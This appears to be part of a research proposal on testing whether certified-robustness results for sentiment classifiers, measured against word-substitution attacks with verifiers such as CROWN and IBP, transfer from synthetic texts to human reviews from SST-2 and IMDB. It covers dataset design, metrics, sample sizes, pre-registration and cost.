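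The attacker may replace a word only with another of the same type, so the label under the rule never changes. This avoids a problem that Wang and colleagues had with four of their seven grammars, where almost any edit to an accepted string changed its true label.

The symbol vocabulary must not be too small. Suppose it has 36 symbols, in four groups of nine interchangeable symbols. The differences between vectors within the groups then span at most 32 directions. A trained layer that compresses 300-number vectors to 64 numbers can discard all 32, so no substitution changes the layer's output and certification is trivial. With 900 symbols in 100 groups, there are 800 such differences, and no useful linear layer can discard them all. The vectors should also stay fixed during training, because otherwise the network could move those of interchangeable symbols closer together.

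Each artificial dataset needs a short version that matches SST-2 sentences in length and a long one that matches IMDB reviews. Short versions would have 6,920 training texts, the number of whole sentences in SST-2's training set, and long versions 25,000, as in IMDB. All would have balanced classes and 1,000 test texts. The share of words with substitutes should also match the human data. In Xie and Alanwar's IMDB data it was 32.9 percent, so about two-thirds of the positions in the artificial strings should hold symbols that the attacker cannot replace. The generator should also copy the number of opinion words per human review, because any one word matters less in a text with ten of them than in a text with two.

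### Networks, verifiers and edits

The networks are an LSTM, a GRU, a minGRU-type model and a small transformer, each with two layers. Their widths should give them roughly the same number of weights, as Wang and colleagues arranged for their five recurrent designs. Each design gets ordinary training and certified training on every dataset.

Mamba would be a natural addition, but it is too slow to verify with CROWN's linear relaxations. Xie and Alanwar ran CROWN on 30 reviews of at most 64 words with a limit of 30 minutes per bound. CROWN finished all 30 on a minGRU-type model with certified training but only five on Mamba.

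The three verifiers are CROWN, interval bound propagation (IBP) and zonotopes. The main perturbation set allows up to eight substitutes for every replaceable word, in any combination. Perturbing one word vector at a time within a ball gives a second measure, which shows how the bounds depend on a word's position.

Training a new network for each dataset changes both the network and the texts. The template, machine-written and human reviews can share a vocabulary, so that a network trained on one of them can be tested on the others without further training. Suppose a template-trained LSTM has 90 percent certified accuracy on templates, while an LSTM trained on SST-2 has 75 percent on templates and 60 percent on SST-2. Of the 30-point drop from 90 to 60 percent, 15 points then come from changing the network and 15 from changing the texts.

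### Putting radii on one scale

A raw certified radius depends on the scale of the word vectors. Multiplying every word vector by ten and dividing the first layer's weights by ten leaves the network's answers unchanged but makes every certified radius ten times as large.

La Malfa and colleagues divide the certified radius by the largest distance within the embedding, which removes the effect of units. But that distance depends on the two words farthest apart in the vocabulary, so a single outlier can shrink every scaled radius. Dividing by the distance from a word to its nearest permitted substitute is more informative. If r is the certified radius for one word and δ is this distance, r/δ below 1 means the ball contains no substitutes. Dividing r by the distance to the farthest substitute shows whether the ball contains all of them.

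For one byte-level model, Xie and Alanwar certified 70.9 percent of reviews at a radius of 0.01. An audit found that this radius was about 200 times smaller than the distance between two byte embeddings, so the certificates covered no replacement of one byte by another.

When every word may change, the verifier can scale the substitute box itself. If x is the original value of a coordinate and [l, u] is its interval in the full box, the scaled interval is

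[x − s(x − l), x + s(u − x)]

The *certified scale* is the largest s at which the verifier succeeds. At s = 1 the box contains every permitted substitute, so a certified scale of 1 or more certifies the whole perturbation set. The certified scale means the same thing for invented symbols and English words. A binary search from 0.001 to 10 on a logarithmic scale finds it to within about 4 percent in eight steps.

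### What to record for each text

For each text, the study should record the length, the number of replaceable words, the margin m, and the gradient of the margin with respect to the word vectors. The gradient is used to compute the sensitivity D, the fastest rate at which the margin could fall as s grows if the network were linear. The study should also record the certified scale, the smallest scale at which an attack succeeds, running times, and time-outs.

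Looseness then follows. If the verifier's lower limit on the margin at scale s is b(s), the looseness at that scale is

R(s) = (m − b(s)) / (sD)

At the certified scale s*, the lower limit has just reached zero, which gives

s* = m / (R(s*) · D)

A smaller margin, a more sensitive network or looser bounds can each lower a certified scale. For example, a text with a margin of 2 and a sensitivity of 4 has a certified scale of 0.5 if the looseness is 1, but 0.05 if the looseness is 10. Margin and sensitivity take one forward and one backward pass to compute, even on a long human review. Researchers would hope to learn the third quantity, looseness, from synthetic data.

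### Telling a fragile network from a weak verifier

A certificate can fail because the model is vulnerable or because the bound is too loose. Xie and Alanwar's Mamba models with standard training had zero certified accuracy on IMDB and 50.3 percent accuracy under attack, so their true robust accuracy could be anywhere between those two figures.

Exhaustive checks can close much of this gap for short texts. If the share of replaceable words is the same as in IMDB, a 17-word sentence has about six. With eight substitutes for each, the sentence has 9⁶ = 531,441 variants, including the original. A small network that processes 100,000 variants per second would take about an hour and a half to check 1,000 such sentences. Sentences with many more replaceable words would still need an attack.

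A second search should look for harmful vectors anywhere in the box, including those that belong to no word. Together with the exhaustive check, it gives a diagnosis for each correctly classified text:

| Harmful combination of words | Harmful vector in the box | Certificate | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | Found | No | Fragile network |
| None exists | Found | No | Box too large for the words it represents |
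| None exists | None found | No | Loose bounds, or a missed vector |
| None exists | None exists | Yes | Robust and certified |

The failures in the second row need a better-shaped region, because tighter bounds could not fix them. If certified accuracy is lower on templates than on word strings, the table shows which kind of failure has become more common.

Long reviews have too many variants to check exhaustively, so the gap between the certified scale and the smallest scale at which an attack succeeds limits what anyone can conclude. If a typical review has a certified scale of 0.4 and an attack succeeds at 0.5, the network is fragile and the verifier is nearly as good as it can be. If the figures are 0.02 and 2.5, either the verifier or the attack is weak. A second, different attack helps only a little. Xie and Alanwar added a genetic search to their greedy attack on 200 reviews per model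 and found no further successes, which makes missed attacks less likely but doesn't rule them out.

### A test for each claim

The claims to test are that certification rates, rankings of methods and trends carry over to human text.

The main experiment would compare the certified accuracy of LSTMs on templates and on SST-2, using certified training and IBP for both. The bounds transfer if the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within 10 points of zero. They fail to transfer if the interval lies entirely beyond 10 points, and any other result is undecided. The undecided category prevents researchers from treating a small, noisy study's failure to find a difference as evidence that there is none. The study should also report the share of correctly classified texts that are certified, because an easy synthetic task raises certified accuracy just by raising ordinary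 accuracy.

Kendall's rank correlation measures how similarly the synthetic and natural datasets rank the methods. It is the share of pairs of methods that both datasets put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Four designs and three verifiers make 12 methods and 66 pairs, so if 60 pairs agree and six disagree, the correlation is 54/66, or about 0.82. The calculation should use only networks with certified training. IBP will probably certify almost nothing after ordinary training, so a ranking that included those networks too would mostly reflect the well-known difference between ordinary and certified training.

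Even on human-written text, rankings will differ somewhat between training runs. Splitting the SST-2 runs into two halves and correlating their rankings shows how much agreement is possible. Transfer could then mean a correlation between templates and SST-2 of at least 0.7 and no more than 0.1 below the correlation between the two halves. A correlation of 0.3 or less would count as failure. Ranking only the three verifiers would be weak evidence, since two random orders of three items agree one time in six.

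To test whether trends transfer, the researchers use the synthetic texts to fit a formula that predicts looseness from length and the number of replaceable words, and then freeze it. For each human review, they combine the predicted looseness with the measured margin and sensitivity to predict the certified scale. The trends transfer if at least 80 percent of the predictions are within a factor of two and the typical error is smaller than when the same formula is fitted to 50 verified human reviews. If fitting to the 50 human reviews works better, the synthetic data has no practical use for this purpose. Transfer fails if the error is no smaller than that from guessing the median synthetic certified scale for every review. Reviews with a certified scale of zero count as misses, because dropping them would remove the cases where the verifier did worst.

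The formula can also be used to test the narrower claim that the length trend carries over from synthetic to human texts. If its slope is negative on synthetic texts and positive on human ones, that claim is false, even if the average prediction is good.

### How many texts and training runs?

If a network has 50 percent certified accuracy on 1,000 texts, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/1,000), or 1.6 points, and the 95 percent interval is about plus or minus 3.1 points. The interval widens to about plus or minus 6.9 points with 200 texts and 9.8 points with 100.

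This interval describes one trained network. Testing it on more texts cannot show how much results vary with the random starting weights, and they can vary a lot. In Xie and Alanwar's first training study, three Mamba models trained with the same recipe had ordinary accuracies of 57.2, 51.9 and 76.1 percent. The standard deviation of certified accuracy between training runs was 1.0 point for CNNs, 4.5 for Mamba and 6.6 for the minGRU-type model. With a gentler schedule and both of Xie and Alanwar's remedies, the minGRU-type model's spread fell to about 1 point for certificates covering every number of copies.

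The table shows the 95 percent interval for a mean over several training runs, from this source of variation alone.

| Training runs | Spread of 1 point | Spread of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±2.5 | ±12.4 |
| 5 | ±1.2 | ±6.2 |
| 10 | ±0.7 | ±3.6 |

For the main comparison, suppose the spread is 5 points and each dataset has 1,000 test texts and ten training runs. The difference between the two certified accuracies then has a standard error of about 3.2 points, with texts and training runs each contributing half of the variance. The study would conclude that the bounds transfer only if the observed difference were below about 4.7 points. If the true difference were zero, it would reach that conclusion about 85 percent of the time with ten runs per dataset, but only about 20 percent of the time with three.

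Comparisons between verifiers are much more precise because the verifiers can run on the same networks and texts. If two verifiers disagree on 60 of 1,000 texts, and one certifies 45 of those while the other certifies 15, their certified rates differ by 3 percentage points, with an interval of plus or minus 1.5. Symbol strings and word strings correspond one to one, so their results can also be paired by text, although their networks still differ.

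Making many comparisons will also produce some false alarms. When Xie and Alanwar enlarged their test sets, they compared the old and new texts on 164 statistics, expected about eight apparent differences by chance, and found five. The proposed study should have one main comparison for each claim and label the rest as exploratory.

### Do the edits keep the label?

The rule guarantees that permitted edits keep the label on symbol strings, word strings and templates, but people have to check this for machine-written and human reviews. A reasonable sample is 200 texts from each dataset, each with one random permitted edit and the most harmful permitted edit found. The random edits show what a typical member of the perturbation set looks like, and the harmful ones show what prevents certification.

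Three people would judge the sentiment of each text without seeing the other version. The sample should include unedited texts, since readers also disagree about those. If 10 percent of random edits change the label, 200 texts would give an interval of about plus or minus 4 percentage points around that rate.

Casadio and colleagues also check machine-generated variants with cosine similarity and ROUGE-N, which counts shared runs of words. ROUGE-N is unsuitable here because replacing "good" with "bad" in a 20-word sentence can reverse its meaning while leaving almost every run intact. Cosine similarity could help identify doubtful substitutes, which people would then judge.

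After the check, the researchers can remove substitutes that reverse the label and verify the uncertified texts again. Existing certificates remain valid, but a full answer would also require retraining the classifier with the shorter list.

### Other explanations to rule out

Some networks are easy to certify because they give every input the same label. In Xie and Alanwar's first training study, every LSTM and GRU with standard certified training did this. Their certified accuracy was 47.4 percent, almost the same as Mamba's average of 47.6. The second study excluded any network with ordinary accuracy below 60 percent or more than 80 percent of its predictions in one class. The proposed study could use the same rule, but it should report how many networks it excludes from each dataset. If it excludes half of the LSTMs on SST-2 and none on templates, that difference should count as a failure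 of transfer.

The training schedule is another possible cause of differences. A schedule tuned on templates would give templates an advantage, so every dataset needs the same tuning budget. Xie and Alanwar compared four schedules on held-out training reviews. Under a rule they had written beforehand, they chose the schedule with the highest certified share among those with at least 82 percent ordinary accuracy. Their held-out reviews covered some of the same films as the training reviews, which can make a network look better than it is. For the same reason, machine-written reviews need different film titles for training and testing.

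A language model used to generate synthetic reviews was probably trained on SST-2 and IMDB, so its reviews may resemble those datasets more than they resemble new human reviews. It may also generate many near-copies, in which case 1,000 texts contain less information than the standard error implies. Using several language models and removing near-copies would help. A set of recent human reviews would be the best check for resemblance to SST-2 and IMDB.

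Slow verifiers time out most often on long texts. If one verifier finishes only the short texts, its average will look too good. The study should report results for the texts that all the verifiers finished, and again for all the texts, with every time-out counted as a failure.

Finally, errors in verification software can look like good results. Xie and Alanwar sampled inputs inside each region and checked that no margin fell below the verifier's lower limit. One violation led them to two errors in version 0.7.0 of auto_LiRPA, a library for linear bounds. For x² with x between 0.5 and 1.5, the library gave an upper limit of 2.0, but the true maximum is 2.25. Such an error could affect one network design more than another and so change their ranking.

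### Fixing the rules in advance

Xie and Alanwar's work is a useful model for pre-registration, the practice of fixing predictions and methods before seeing the results. They wrote the criteria for each experiment before its main run and used a script to apply them to the output. For later experiments, they also recorded a hash, a short fingerprint of the specification and code that changes if anyone edits them. A table fixed in advance listed which conclusion each outcome would allow.

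The first training study failed four of its five criteria, and its stopping rule ended that line of work. The second study used new criteria, and its main prediction held for the minGRU-type model but not for Mamba.

After a trial run on a few texts, they replaced their criterion about growing looseness in LSTMs and GRUs. They reported both versions and did not count the new one as a confirmed prediction. They also amended a rule that would have voided an entire analysis because a single uncertified review failed a technical check. Trial runs should therefore test the rules as well as the code, on texts that the main study will not use.

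The dates of these specifications come from the laboratory's own log. If the laboratory deposited each specification with a public registry before training started, outsiders could confirm that the specification came first.

### Cost and a smaller first study

Testing five kinds of text at two lengths, with four designs, two training methods and ten runs of each combination, requires 800 networks. Xie and Alanwar's second study trained 78 small networks in about 75 GPU-hours. At that rate, 800 networks would take under 800 GPU-hours, and the short texts should take less.

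IBP takes little time, at 0.15 seconds for a batch of ten reviews on an LSTM. CROWN is much slower. Xie and Alanwar needed almost three minutes per bound for a word 64 steps from the end, and the time grew roughly with the square of the distance. That suggests a bound for a 17-word sentence would take about 12 seconds, so an eight-step search on 200 sentences would take about five hours per network. For the 200 short-text networks with certified training, the total would be about 1,100 hours on four processor threads. Changing every word at once, or using a transformer, could take longer. CROWN is impractical on long reviews because it reached the 30-minute limit at about 250 words on an LSTM. The comparison of all three verifiers therefore has to be limited to short texts.

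A first version could train LSTMs and minGRU-type models on symbol strings, templates and SST-2, using certified training and five runs for each combination of model and dataset. The researchers would verify all 30 networks with IBP and check them exhaustively where possible. This would measure the spread between training runs, which determines how many runs the full study needs, and could detect a gap of 20 points or more between templates and SST-2. It could not test rankings with only two designs and one verifier. If the LSTMs cannot reach 75 percent ordinary accuracy on SST-2 with certified training, the researchers should fix the training before building more datasets.
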